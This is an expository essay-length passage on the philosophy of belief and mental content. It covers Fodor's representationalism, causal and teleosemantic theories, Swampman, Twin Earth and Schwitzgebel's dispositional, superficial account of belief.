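Most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats. Daniel Dennett, who used this example in the 1970s, guessed that the thought had not occurred to any of his readers before. It is implausible that they had all stored a sentence about it. Similarly, someone who believes that there are eight planets seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, fewer than 127 and so on without end. She can't have stored each of these beliefs separately.

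Beliefs about everyday objects raise the same problem as beliefs about infinite series of numbers. Schwitzgebel imagines Cynthia, who has four bottles of a cheap beer called Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. We can describe what she believes about them more or less precisely, by location, price, brand, number, container and so on. Nine such variables with ten possible values each give a billion slightly different possible beliefs. If she stored even 1 per cent of them, she would have ten million representations of the four bottles.

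Fodor restricts his theory to what he calls core cases, in which a belief helps cause a thought or action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". A reader's belief about zebras had no effects until Dennett raised the subject, so it needed no representation. She forms one when she considers the question and answers it.

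This deals with idle beliefs, but it is less clear what to say about active ones. When the driver turns off before the river, she believes that the bridge is closed, that it is closed this week, and that her usual route is blocked, and any of these beliefs would explain the turn. Schwitzgebel calls the problem of saying which one caused it the problem of causal specification. On Fodor's view there must be an exact answer, even if nobody can discover it. A representationalist can accept this and say that everyday explanations are less precise than the facts in the driver's brain. Schwitzgebel finds that hard to take seriously. Ordinary explanations do seem good enough without an exact answer, though this doesn't show that there isn't one.

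Another common proposal is that a person also believes whatever she can quickly derive from her stored beliefs. On this view, if Cynthia has stored the belief that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, she tacitly believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles there. The proposal doesn't require her to store billions of beliefs, but it seems to count too much as belief. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Someone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but she doesn't seem to believe it until she does the sum. Schwitzgebel would say that she is disposed to believe it but doesn't yet believe it.

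He also points out that everything follows from a contradiction, so a person with two conflicting representations might believe everything. This objection is weaker, because a representationalist can count as beliefs only the conclusions the person would readily draw, and people don't infer just anything from their inconsistencies. The case of 112 is harder to exclude, since she would readily draw that conclusion if asked.

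If beliefs are stored as maps, one map could account for many beliefs. A map of the solar system represents that there are eight planets, that there are fewer than nine, and that there are fewer than 127. But a map can also represent things the person doesn't believe. If three towns on a map form a triangle, the angles between them add up to 180 degrees, but someone who has the map and has never studied geometry may not believe this about the towns.

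### Can experiments separate stored from inferred beliefs?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that psychologists can find out which beliefs people have stored. Other things being equal, inferring something takes longer than retrieving it. If someone has stored "there are eight planets" but not "there are fewer than 127 planets", she should be quicker to judge that the first is true. She won't be able to judge a sentence at all until she has acquired all the concepts in it.

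They qualify this prediction. Someone may take longer to recall an old password, which she has stored, than to judge whether there have been more atoms in the universe or more presidents named Bush, a question she has never considered. So response times alone can't identify a stored belief. Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could separate the time spent on inference from the time spent processing the words, or from other things that make a question easy or hard. An experimenter could use the same sentence throughout and compare people who have considered it before with people who haven't, but having read a sentence before may itself make it quicker to read. This practical difficulty doesn't show that the distinction between stored and inferred beliefs is unreal, but it does mean that representationalists currently have little evidence about which beliefs are stored and which are inferred.

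In *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, Frise (2018) draws on psychology to argue that if believing P requires a special relation to a representation of P, then nobody has any stored beliefs, because memory doesn't store representations of the required kind. If he is right, a representationalist would have to say that the driver has no belief about the bridge while she is asleep. One could reply that her memory need only contain enough to rebuild the representation in the morning. But then she believes overnight without having the representation, and her belief about the bridge, supposedly a standard case, looks much like the belief about zebras.

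### The chess program's queen

Dennett gives another example in a 1977 review of Fodor's book, where he recalls a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program meant that the queen should come out early, and this couldn't be quickly derived from any sentence the program stored. The habit was a by-product of many other features.

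Fodor replies by distinguishing representations from the rules by which a system uses them. The program represents positions on the board, and perhaps some rules for moving the pieces. It never consults a rule about bringing the queen out early, so his theory gives no reason to expect it to contain one. Similarly, a person can infer Q from "P" and "if P then Q" without representing the rule she is following. Some rules must work this way, because a person who had to consult a rule before every step would also need a rule for consulting it.

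This explains how the program can behave as it does without the representation, but it doesn't settle whether the programmer's remark was true. Few philosophers think a chess program of that period had beliefs, so perhaps the remark was only a convenient way of speaking. But a human chess player might also always bring her queen out early because of how she learned the game, without ever having represented this as a good policy. Her opponents might predict her play very well by assuming she believes it is one.

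### How much can a representationalist concede?

A representationalist can accept that Cynthia believes what she could swiftly derive from her stored representations without becoming a dispositionalist. On this view, Cynthia believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles only because she has some representation of her beer. But the representationalist gives up the claim that believing P normally requires a representation of P, since nearly all of Cynthia's beliefs about her fridge are exceptions. The representationalist also has to say which conclusions are close enough to what Cynthia has stored, and the obvious test is whether she is disposed to draw them readily.

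To account for the chess player, representationalists would have to concede more. If she believes that she should bring her queen out early simply because her play fits that pattern, then that belief does not depend on a representation, even indirectly. Applied to all beliefs, this account would turn representationalism into dispositionalism or interpretationism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

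Fodor can avoid this because he wants to identify states that resemble everyday beliefs and that a science of the mind can use, not to capture everything people call belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum likewise expect psychology to override many of our intuitions about who believes what. On this approach, the chess player may lack the belief even if her opponents reliably win by assuming she has it.

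## What makes an inner state about one thing rather than another?

Fodor's definition of belief requires the driver to have a mental representation that means that the bridge is closed, but it doesn't explain why the representation has this meaning. If the representation has parts that work like words, its meaning may follow from what the parts stand for and how they fit together. But then something has to make one of the parts stand for the bridge rather than the tunnel or nothing at all.

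A road sign means what it does because people have settled on a use for it, but nobody has settled on a use for a pattern of activity in the driver's brain. Many philosophers therefore look for a naturalistic theory of content, one that explains what a mental state is about without relying on other facts about meaning. They often start from cases in which one thing is a sign of another although nobody intended it to be. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years, and certain spots mean that a child has measles. If the child doesn't have measles, her spots didn't mean that she did, so this "natural meaning" can't be false. Much of the difficulty lies in explaining how beliefs can be.

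### Horses, and cows on dark nights

A photograph shows Judy and not her identical twin, Trudy, because Judy was in front of the camera, even if the picture looks just as much like Trudy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to introduce the view that a mental state is about whatever causes it in the right way. Fred Dretske developed a version of this view in terms of information. Roughly, a state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and the probability of C, given R and certain background conditions, is 1.

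Suppose a farmer's brain goes into a certain state, H, whenever she sees a horse. On dark nights, cows put her in H too. We want to say that H means *horse* and that she is mistaken when a cow triggers it. But if H is about whatever causes it, H means *horse or cow on a dark night*, and she is right about the cow. Each apparent mistake adds its cause to what H means, so she can never be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted meaning. Dretske's notion of indication doesn't solve it, because H sometimes occurs without a horse and so doesn't indicate one.

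One could say that only the causes that operate in normal conditions count, since in daylight only horses trigger H. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain why H couldn't mean *horse* in good light and *horse or cow* in bad light. Dretske proposed in 1981 that H gets its meaning during a learning period, while a teacher corrects the farmer's errors. Fodor replied that if a cow had wandered past on a dark night during the lessons, it would have triggered H then too, so it isn't clear why she learned to detect horses and not horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights. We could answer that the teacher meant her to learn about horses, but that would explain the content of her state by the content of the teacher's.

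Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and later refined, is called asymmetric dependence. He noticed that cows trigger H only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering H, cows would stop too, since the farmer would no longer be mistaking them for the sort of thing that triggers it. But if cows stopped triggering H, perhaps because she bought a better torch, horses would go on triggering it. H therefore means *horse* if three conditions hold:

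1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. If anything else causes H, its doing so depends on horses' causing H, and horses' causing H doesn't depend on it.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

The last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dog, which came to salivate at a bell because it already salivated at food. Its salivation doesn't mean *food* in the way a thought does. The theory also deals with causes that involve no mistake. Asking the farmer which animal pulls the cart may make her think of horses, but only because H is already connected to horses.

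An obvious objection is that an electrode in the farmer's brain could trigger H whether or not horses did. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that, since this is probably true of nearly all brain states, the second condition will hardly ever hold. Another problem is that horses trigger H by way of a certain appearance. If that appearance no longer triggered H, horses wouldn't either, but if horses came to look different, the old appearance could still trigger it. So if there were only one such appearance, H would seem to mean the appearance rather than the animal. But many different sights and sounds of horses trigger H, so there may be no single connection on which all the others depend.

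A deeper difficulty is explaining why cows' power to trigger H should depend on horses' power to do so. Fodor can't give the natural answer, that H means *horse* and the farmer takes the cow for a horse, because the dependence is supposed to explain what H means. He can insist that the dependence is simply a fact about which laws hold, but without some account of the mechanism, it is hard to tell whether the dependence is the source of H's meaning or one of its consequences.

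### What a state is for

A column of mercury in a glass tube rises and falls with both temperature and air pressure. It measures temperature in a thermometer but could measure pressure in a pressure gauge, because people use the two instruments for different purposes. Natural selection or learning may also have given purposes to brain states. Theories of content that rely on such purposes are called teleosemantic.

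They allow for error because something can have a function and fail to perform it. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. Karen Neander defines an organ's function, roughly, as the effect that led natural selection to favour the genes for that type of organ, because it helped the creature's ancestors survive and reproduce. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The farmer's state could then have the function of indicating horses even when a cow triggers it.

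Dretske himself saw that a state's history may not settle what its function is to indicate. His example was a kind of sea bacteria that oxygen harms. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere that direction slopes downwards, so the magnets guide the bacteria towards sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have misrepresented something if their function is to indicate water without oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly. Both descriptions fit the history, since the magnets helped earlier bacteria to find the sediment by aligning them with the field.

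Few people would object to saying that bacteria represent nothing, but the same problem arises when a person sees a chair across the room, because her visual system detects the chair by detecting light. If her visual state represented only the light, it would be hard to explain why she walks over and sits down. Dretske replied that a creature represents the more distant thing if it can keep learning new ways of detecting it, because then there is no fixed list of nearer things that its state could represent instead. Critics dispute whether this works. Requiring this ability in every case also seems to rule out error in innate perceptual systems, and Dretske later appears to have dropped the general requirement.

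### The frog's fly

A frog will flick its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and so catches flies. Suppose that in its pond, all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Fodor argued that we could then describe the function of the frog's visual system equally well as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things. If the frog snaps at a dark pellet that an experimenter throws past it, it has made a mistake only under the first description. But if the content of the frog's state depends on which description we choose, a theory that explains content by function hasn't explained it in naturalistic terms.

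Teleosemanticists have tried to settle this in several ways, with different results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out the two main ones. Ruth Millikan looks mainly at the system that uses the state. In the frog, this is the mechanism that controls the tongue, and its function is to get food. Frogs still have this mechanism because it got them food in the past, and it did so when the state occurred in the presence of something nutritious. So for Millikan the state means *frog food here now*, and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Neander looks at the system that produces the state. The frog's eyes and brain can't respond to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured them for doing so. For her, the state means that something small, dark and moving is present. The frog is then right about the pellet, though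 it would misrepresent if brain damage made it snap at the experimenter's hand.

Neander's theory fits better with how scientists explain vision, as they usually assume that the brain represents the surface features of a thing before its deeper properties. Millikan's makes better sense of what the behaviour achieves. Paul Pietroski illustrates the choice with a story about imaginary creatures called the kimu, who are colour-blind until a mutation causes some of them to go into a state, B, when they see something red. They enjoy being in B, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the red sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection favours B for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, B means something like *no snorf here*. Yet the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag in the middle of a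 pack of them, the kimu would rush to join it. Millikan accepts this result, but Pietroski thinks it is plainly wrong. If we want content to explain what the kimu will do next, the flag example is a good reason to agree with him.

Other philosophers accept that the frog's state has no precise content. Dennett sees no problem with this, and Karl Bergman argues that the indeterminacy resembles ordinary vagueness and needn't spread to human beliefs. But Frances Egan says, in The Brains Blog discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as determinate as we normally think mental representations have.

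Another doubt applies to both causal theories and teleosemantics. Perhaps nothing is really coloured, in which case our experiences of colour are wrong in the same way every time. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this. If content comes from what our states track, or once tracked, it is hard to see how those states could have represented colours that were never there.

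### From frogs to beliefs

Evolution can't have favoured a particular brain state for indicating closed bridges, so teleosemanticists usually say that the contents of most human concepts depend on functions that come from learning or from the functions of the mechanisms that produce those concepts. David Papineau explains the contents of beliefs through desires. He says that a desire is for whatever it has the function of bringing about, and that a belief is true, roughly, in the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. If someone who wants food looks in the fridge because of a certain belief, that belief is true if there is food in the fridge.

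The driver's case is harder. If she only wants to get to work, her detour will succeed whether or not the bridge is closed, provided the longer road is open. The bridge matters only if she also wants to take the quickest route, and even then her success depends on her other beliefs about the roads. Papineau therefore applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs, and finds the content of one belief by comparing the different sets that include it. Even a whole set of true beliefs doesn't guarantee success, since her car might break down for reasons she has no beliefs about. It also isn't obvious how a desire to change the past could have the function of bringing about that change. Papineau could reply that people build such desires from concepts that got their content in simpler desires, but he would need to explain in detail how they do so.

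### Swampman

In a 1986 address (excerpted in Language Log's *Retraction Watch*), Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp while, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home, appears to greet Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it never learned any of them by dealing with the things they stand for.

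Teleosemanticists reach a similar conclusion for a somewhat different reason. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on their usual account of functions, none of his parts has a function and none of his states is about anything. Many people find this incredible. Swampman would answer questions about philosophy as well as Davidson did. If he also has Davidson's sensations, it presumably seems to him that something in front of him is red, and that looks like a state with content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* includes an informal survey in which Swampman was the main thing that kept the author's naturalist colleagues from accepting teleosemantics.

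In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) replies that Swampman only seems to be one of us. Psychologists can learn about most humans by studying a few, because humans inherit copies of the same genes and natural selection keeps removing harmful variations. No such process connects Swampman to the rest of us. He resembles other people only because he accidentally resembles Davidson. His brain isn't supposed to do anything, so thinking is no more its function than making good soup for a cannibal. Nothing therefore makes his use of it correct or incorrect, and Millikan concludes that he doesn't think at all.

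The point about genes shows at most that human psychology doesn't cover Swampman. It wouldn't cover Martians either, and they could still have beliefs. The argument that Swampman has no thoughts therefore depends mostly on the claim that thinking requires a function, and someone who finds it obvious that Swampman has thoughts will deny that claim.

Other teleosemanticists compare their theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. Water without H₂O is impossible, though it was natural to suppose otherwise in 1700, and perhaps a Swampman with beliefs is impossible in the same way. Papineau concedes that Swampman might have beliefs. He says that teleosemantics only describes what beliefs are in the actual world, much as one might say what fills a role here without saying what could fill it elsewhere. One can also define functions without history. Bence Nanay, for example, says roughly that a trait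 has the function of doing something if doing it *would* help the organism to survive and reproduce. Swampman's states could then have content from the start. (*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) also proposes conditions for representation that don't mention evolution or learning.) Critics have attacked Nanay's account, but it shows that one can reject history without giving up the idea that content depends on function.

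### Whales and salmon

The theories so far work best for things that can affect us. They are less promising for the word "and", or for thoughts about tomorrow, which tomorrow can't have caused. Conceptual-role theorists, who include Gilbert Harman and Ned Block, start from how a thinker uses a representation. Suppose she joins *P* and *Q* with a symbol. If she is ready to infer *P* from the combination, to infer *Q* from it, and to form it when she accepts both, then the symbol means *and*. The driver's state may be about the bridge partly because it leads her to conclude that cars can't cross the river there. This approach also suits the case of Lois Lane, who draws different conclusions from "Superman is here" and "Clark Kent is here", though the man is the same.

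But inferences connect each belief to many others. Suppose that Ana and Ben both say that salmon are fish. Ana also thinks that whales are fish, while Ben thinks they are mammals. Ana will infer that some fish breathe air through a hole in their heads, and Ben won't. If all their inferences count towards what they mean by "fish", they don't mean the same thing by it, and they don't even share the belief about salmon.

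Holists, who hold that a belief's content depends on its place in the whole network, accept this result or something close to it. One problem with their view is that perhaps no two people ever believe exactly the same thing, since everyone differs from everyone else about something. Another is how to describe Ana's learning that whales are mammals. Strict holism implies that she has changed all her beliefs about fish, including the one about salmon, when we want to say only that she has changed her mind about whales. It also implies that she and Ben never disagreed about whether whales are fish, because the claim she affirmed was different from the one he denied.

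A holist can soften this by saying that Ana's and Ben's beliefs about salmon are similar in content, which may be enough to explain why both would look for salmon at the fishmonger's. She then has to say what makes two contents similar. If she says that they occur in similar inferences, she has to explain what makes those inferences similar, which raises the same question again.

Alternatively, only some inferences might fix the meaning of "fish". Perhaps anyone who means *fish* must infer *animal*, but needn't have any particular view about whales. Ana and Ben would then share their belief about salmon. This requires a principled distinction between inferences that belong to a word's meaning and those that only reflect beliefs about the world. W. V. Quine argued that there is no such distinction. The whale case shows why it is hard to draw, since someone could reasonably say either that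 not being a mammal is part of what "fish" means or that zoologists discovered that fish aren't mammals.

Atomists like Fodor avoid the problem by denying that inferences determine content. If Ana's and Ben's mental words for fish are both connected to fish in the right way, their beliefs about salmon have the same content, whatever they think about whales. That seems right. But atomism also allows someone to believe that salmon are fish while drawing no conclusions from it, not even that salmon are animals. Stephen Stich described an elderly woman, Mrs T, who had lost so much of her memory that she could no longer say whether McKinley was dead, though she still said he was assassinated. Most people doubt that she believes he was assassinated. An atomist could say that Mrs T has lost the concept of assassination, or that her state no longer plays the role of a belief, but not that its content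 disappeared merely because she can no longer draw the inferences.

### Twin Earth

Conceptual-role theories also face an objection that has nothing to do with whales. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps isn't H₂O. It has some other composition, which he called XYZ. People there call it "water". Before modern chemistry, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Now take someone on Earth at that time and his double on Twin Earth:

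1. The two are alike inside and draw all the same inferences.
2. When the man on Earth thinks that water is good to drink, his thought is about H₂O, while his double's thought is about XYZ.
3. So what goes on inside a person doesn't settle what his thoughts are about.

Putnam concluded that the meanings of words "just ain't in the head". He and many others extended this conclusion to beliefs. The doubles can't be exact copies, because human bodies contain water, but one could tell the same story about a substance that bodies don't contain.

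The important claim is that their thoughts are about different liquids. One could object that before chemistry "water" meant any clear, drinkable liquid of the kind found in rivers, so both men were thinking of the same broad category. Putnam answers that people used the word for whatever had the same underlying nature as the liquid around them, even before they knew what that nature was. If a traveller had brought a bottle of XYZ to Earth, people would have called it water, and later chemists would have said they were wrong.

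If he is right, a conceptual role confined to the head can't fully determine content. Block responded by dividing meaning in two. An inner role explains how a person reasons and behaves, and a relation to the world determines what his thoughts refer to. The content the doubles share is called narrow content, and some philosophers think it is enough for psychology, since the two men behave alike. Harman preferred to extend conceptual role beyond the head to include the relations between a person's thoughts and the liquid he drinks.

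Twin Earth also poses some difficulty for causal theorists. XYZ would trigger the Earth man's thoughts about water just as reliably as H₂O does. If either liquid lost this power, the other would too, so neither connection depends on the other in the one-sided way that Fodor's theory requires. Teleosemanticists have an easier answer, because only H₂O played a part in how the man and his ancestors came to have such thoughts.

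### Can a role include a history?

In Millikan's variation on Putnam's story, someone secretly moves Putnam to Twin Earth, where he takes his double's place. From then on, XYZ causes his "water" thoughts, and those thoughts lead him to drink XYZ. But he learned to have such thoughts on Earth, where water is H₂O. If they are still about H₂O when he arrives, as seems plausible, then a thought's causal role doesn't determine what it is about, even when that role includes the thinker's surroundings. Millikan concludes that only history can determine what a thought refers to.

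Functionalism and teleosemantics can conflict. Two states with exactly the same causes and effects now play the same functional role, but they could have the function of indicating different things if they evolved or developed differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on belief lists three ways to resolve the conflict, and remarks that philosophers haven't discussed the issue as fully as they should. These solutions have different implications for a driver who formed by accident in a swamp this morning and is now turning off before the river.

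The first option is to deny that the remote past matters and hold that conceptual role alone determines content, as Harman does. The swamp driver then believes that the bridge is closed, or something very like it, as soon as she exists. This preserves functionalism, but anyone who accepts it has to deal with holism and explain away the intuition about the man who moved to Twin Earth.

Alternatively, a functionalist can say that a state's causal role makes it a representation, while something else, such as its history, determines what it represents. This fits Fodor's two-part definition, which separates a belief's role from its meaning, although Fodor didn't rely on history. The functionalist then has to give up the claim that functional role makes a state the *particular* belief it is. This view also has the odd result that the driver in the swamp has a state that does everything a belief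 does but isn't a belief about anything.

The remaining option is to also count as typical causes whatever caused such states in the believer's youth or in her ancestors, or whatever natural selection made the system respond to. Lewis's functionalism can accommodate this more easily than Putnam's, since Lewis already lets a state count as a belief because of what it typically does in others of the same kind. Teleosemanticists can also describe functions as dispositions that natural selection favoured, which makes the two views sound even closer. But the swamp driver would then have no belief about the bridge, even though she would pass every test of how her mind now works. Someone who became a functionalist because she thought such tests were enough will probably prefer to drop the historical condition.

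## Is a pattern of dispositions enough, whatever lies underneath?

Dispositionalists say that the driver who formed by accident in a swamp believes that the bridge is closed, because she is taking the longer road, would warn a colleague, and would be startled to see cars on the bridge. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, says that a believer needn't have any history at all, unless she couldn't have the right dispositions without one. He says that her brain, likewise, matters only because it keeps those dispositions in place.

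### Fitting a stereotype

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, starts from Gilbert Ryle's view but includes much that an observer can't see. The driver has behavioural dispositions, such as to turn off before the river and to say "It's closed" when asked. She also has phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at seeing cars on the bridge. Her cognitive dispositions are dispositions to enter further mental states, such as concluding that the ferry will be full.

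Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with a belief its stereotype. To believe that the bridge is closed is to match that belief's stereotype well enough, in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. People don't need to have listed the dispositions in advance. Probably nobody has wondered what it would be like to believe that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, but we can immediately say that such a believer would expect a mess if the ball cracked.

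He thinks that personality traits work the same way. An extravert enjoys parties, talks a lot and likes meeting people. Something in her brain explains this, but being an extravert consists in the pattern, not in whatever explains it. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2012) gives an example that seems to fall between a trait and a belief. A man believes he is God's gift to women. He takes his charm for granted and explains away every rebuff, but he may never say the words to himself, and he may be an atheist, who wouldn't believe them literally. If beliefs and traits are alike, it isn't surprising that his attitude is hard to classify.

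One disposition can also belong to several stereotypes. Someone who believes that there are eight planets has most of what it takes to believe that there is one fewer than nine, so a dispositionalist needn't ask which of the two she has stored. Even belief and desire can overlap in this way. Schwitzgebel once had a neighbour, whom he calls Ethan, with an expensive new pickup truck and no money for a four-year university. If Ethan generally lives as though the truck matters more, we can say that he values it more, wants it more or believes that it is more important, and these descriptions differ only in emphasis. This seems right for Ethan, and a dispositionalist can still distinguish the resident who wants the bridge to be closed from the driver, because the two would behave very differently on a Tuesday morning.

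Moore and Botterill argue that neither the wider range of dispositions nor the appeal to stereotypes rescues dispositionalism. One problem is that stereotypes can be false. Fashion models, for example, might stereotypically lack wit without actually lacking it. If everyone came to expect people who believe a bridge is closed to hum, would the driver have to hum to count as believing it? Schwitzgebel could reply that this would change which pattern the word "believes" picks out without changing anything about her. But he then leaves ordinary speakers to decide which patterns count as belief, and anyone who expects psychology to discover what beliefs are will object.

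Chisholm's objection does less damage here than it did to the behaviourists. Schwitzgebel doesn't mind if a description of the driver's dispositions has to mention her desires, because he isn't trying to define belief in non-mental terms. (He has since suggested that Lewis's method could in principle replace the terms for cognitive dispositions with variables, leaving only behaviour and experience.)

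He is similarly flexible about Twin Earth. The man on Earth and his double share most of their dispositions, but only the man on Earth is disposed to treat a glass of H₂O as the same stuff he drank as a child. Whether they share a belief depends on which dispositions we care about. If both were engineers on water-treatment projects and someone swapped them, each newcomer would, for his colleagues' purposes, have the same opinions as the man he replaced. This fits our wavering intuitions about the case better than a fixed verdict would. It does little to explain content, though, because describing someone as disposed to say something that means "the bridge is closed" already assumes that meaning.

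### Silent and paralysed believers

The driver may say nothing to her colleague because she wants the longer road to herself. We wouldn't conclude from this that she doesn't believe the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel says that the dispositions in a stereotype hold only when other things are equal, just as traffic in Los Angeles slows around five on weekdays unless there is a holiday or a freak snowstorm. In his example, Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge but doesn't offer any to a guest, because he is stingy or because speaking would set off a bomb, and either reason excuses him. But if Joe denies having beer when he is under no threat, isn't lying and has understood the question, he has no such excuse, and we start to think that he doesn't realise it is there.

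Paralysis excuses the absence of nearly all outward behaviour. If a paralysed driver still feels sure that the bridge is closed and draws the usual conclusions, most people would say that she believes it. Schwitzgebel compares her to Galen Strawson's "Weather Watchers", imaginary creatures that have thoughts and hopes about the weather but cannot act on them. A behaviourist could say that the driver would act if she recovered, but the Weather Watchers have no lost ability to recover. Schwitzgebel can instead cite what they experience and infer as grounds for saying that they have beliefs.

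Other combinations are harder to classify. Suppose she feels passionately confident that the bridge is closed and can move and speak freely, but has no inclination to say so or act on it. Schwitzgebel expects our intuitions about this case to break down or diverge. He expects much the same if she takes the detour but experiences only the sound of a trumpet. On his view, a creature with no experiences at all would be at best a borderline believer, though he has coined the term "belief*" for a state that requires only the behavioural dispositions.

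A critic might say that we excuse the paralysed driver because we already take her to believe that the bridge is closed, so we must have something other than her dispositions in mind. Schwitzgebel's best answer is that an excused failure is limited to particular circumstances. Joe would fit the stereotype again if the bomb were gone, whereas an unexcused denial suggests that he would also fail to fit it in many other situations. Schwitzgebel admits that no one could apply this rule mechanically. But he thinks we judge exceptions to scientific generalisations in the same way, so a dispositionalist is no worse off than a geologist who says that rivers erode their outer banks.

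### Superficial and deep accounts

Schwitzgebel calls his account of belief superficial, without meaning it as a criticism. A superficial account of a property identifies having it with a pattern in some class of surface features, while a deep account identifies having it with something underneath that explains the pattern. A superficial account might define a cat as an animal with fur, four legs and a habit of chasing mice. Someone with a deep account might define it by its DNA or ancestry, and would deny that a perfect copy that formed by chance was a cat. Schwitzgebel counts private experience as a surface feature, even though it isn't visible from outside, but not brain states or a hidden computational architecture.

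Pober and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *When Is a Theory Superficial?*, revise the distinction so that a superficial account can mention causes. Calling a substance a poison tells us that it harms people who swallow it, which can identify what caused a death but explains very little about how. Calling it cyanide tells us something about its chemistry, which lets us predict much more. Similarly, decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA, Mendel's followers could say that an allele was whatever made peas differ. On the revised view, superficial posits explain only what they were introduced to explain, while deep ones yield further predictions that could prove false. Some kinds of functionalism are then superficial too, plausibly including an early version of Lewis's.

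### An alien, a giraffe and an invented word

The main argument for a superficial account starts with a creature whose insides are as different from ours as possible. In Schwitzgebel's version, an alien monitoring our internet sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils. It utters a sentence combining its word for such dungarees with its word for whatever disgusts it. It would never buy a pair, except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Its feelings and inferences also match those of a human who finds plaid dungarees hideous. Most of us would naturally say it believes they are hideous.

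Schwitzgebel also describes the reverse case, in which a future brain scanner finds a mental sentence in Andi's belief box meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall. Yet Andi would guess that they are born no more than three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her the truth. Nothing is interfering with her reactions. Schwitzgebel thinks she plainly doesn't believe that giraffes are born six feet tall, despite the scanner's finding.

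Many deep theorists would agree about Andi. On Fodor's definition, a sentence that never does what beliefs do isn't in the belief box. Lewis might have to disagree, because he counts the madman's state as pain on the basis of what that state does in most people. Schwitzgebel challenges anyone who ties inner structure to behaviour to find the case where their theory lets the two differ most, and then ask whether we would rather go by the structure or the behaviour.

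Schwitzgebel's invented word "schmelieve" is meant to show why we would identify belief by dispositions rather than inner architecture. In his example, your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan has all the same dispositions but a different inner architecture, so a deep theorist says that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. You would soon want a third word for what the two have in common, to use when choosing birthday presents or talking about new acquaintances whose architecture you didn't know. Schwitzgebel concludes that what this third word describes is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

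This is a good argument about everyday life, but scientists often need narrower terms. A doctor who knows that a patient has swallowed poison still wants to know whether it was cyanide. A psychologist could accept the everyday use of "believe" for both friends and keep a technical term for Trina's state. Schwitzgebel replies that a definition based on human architecture would give us a science of humans, or perhaps of mammals, and would exclude aliens and artificial systems without considering their case. He was more conciliatory in his 2000 paper, where he said he meant his account to supplement representational approaches, not replace them.

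### Half-forgotten names

In a 2026 chapter, Schwitzgebel argues for dispositionalism and raises three problems for representationalists. Two of them, about tacit belief and causal specification, came up earlier. The third, the Problem of Indiscrete Belief, is that beliefs come and go gradually, while stored representations seem to be either present or absent.

Forgetting is the clearest example. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, recalls that at college he knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Later he could no longer produce it but could still pick it out from similar names. He became less and less reliable at this, until he had forgotten the name completely. He sees no moment at which he lost the belief. This is different from losing confidence, because at the same stage he might have been quite sure of the name with one prompt and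 had no idea with another.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that a representation can be fully stored but only partly accessible. It may be available to more or fewer mental systems, or with more or less effort, and tests of recall and recognition can help distinguish these cases. This explains the forgotten name rather well. But it also commits them to saying that the man who forgot the name still had the belief for as long as the representation was stored, even if almost nothing could bring it back. A dispositionalist will find that arbitrary.

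### Do dispositions need inner causes?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mainly object that dispositionalists describe what believers do without explaining it. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Likewise, they argue, the driver's disposition to turn off before the river can't make her turn without a mental event, such as the activation of a representation.

A dispositionalist could say that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if this is a brain state, the dispositionalist needs a generalisation about which brain states go with which beliefs, and they think none exists. If it is a psychological state, the obvious candidate is a representation, and the dispositionalist has adopted his opponents' explanation. They also argue from inference, in which believing P, and believing that P implies Q, causes someone to believe Q.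 Schwitzgebel accepts that beliefs lead to other beliefs in this way, so it seems he can't deny that beliefs are causes.

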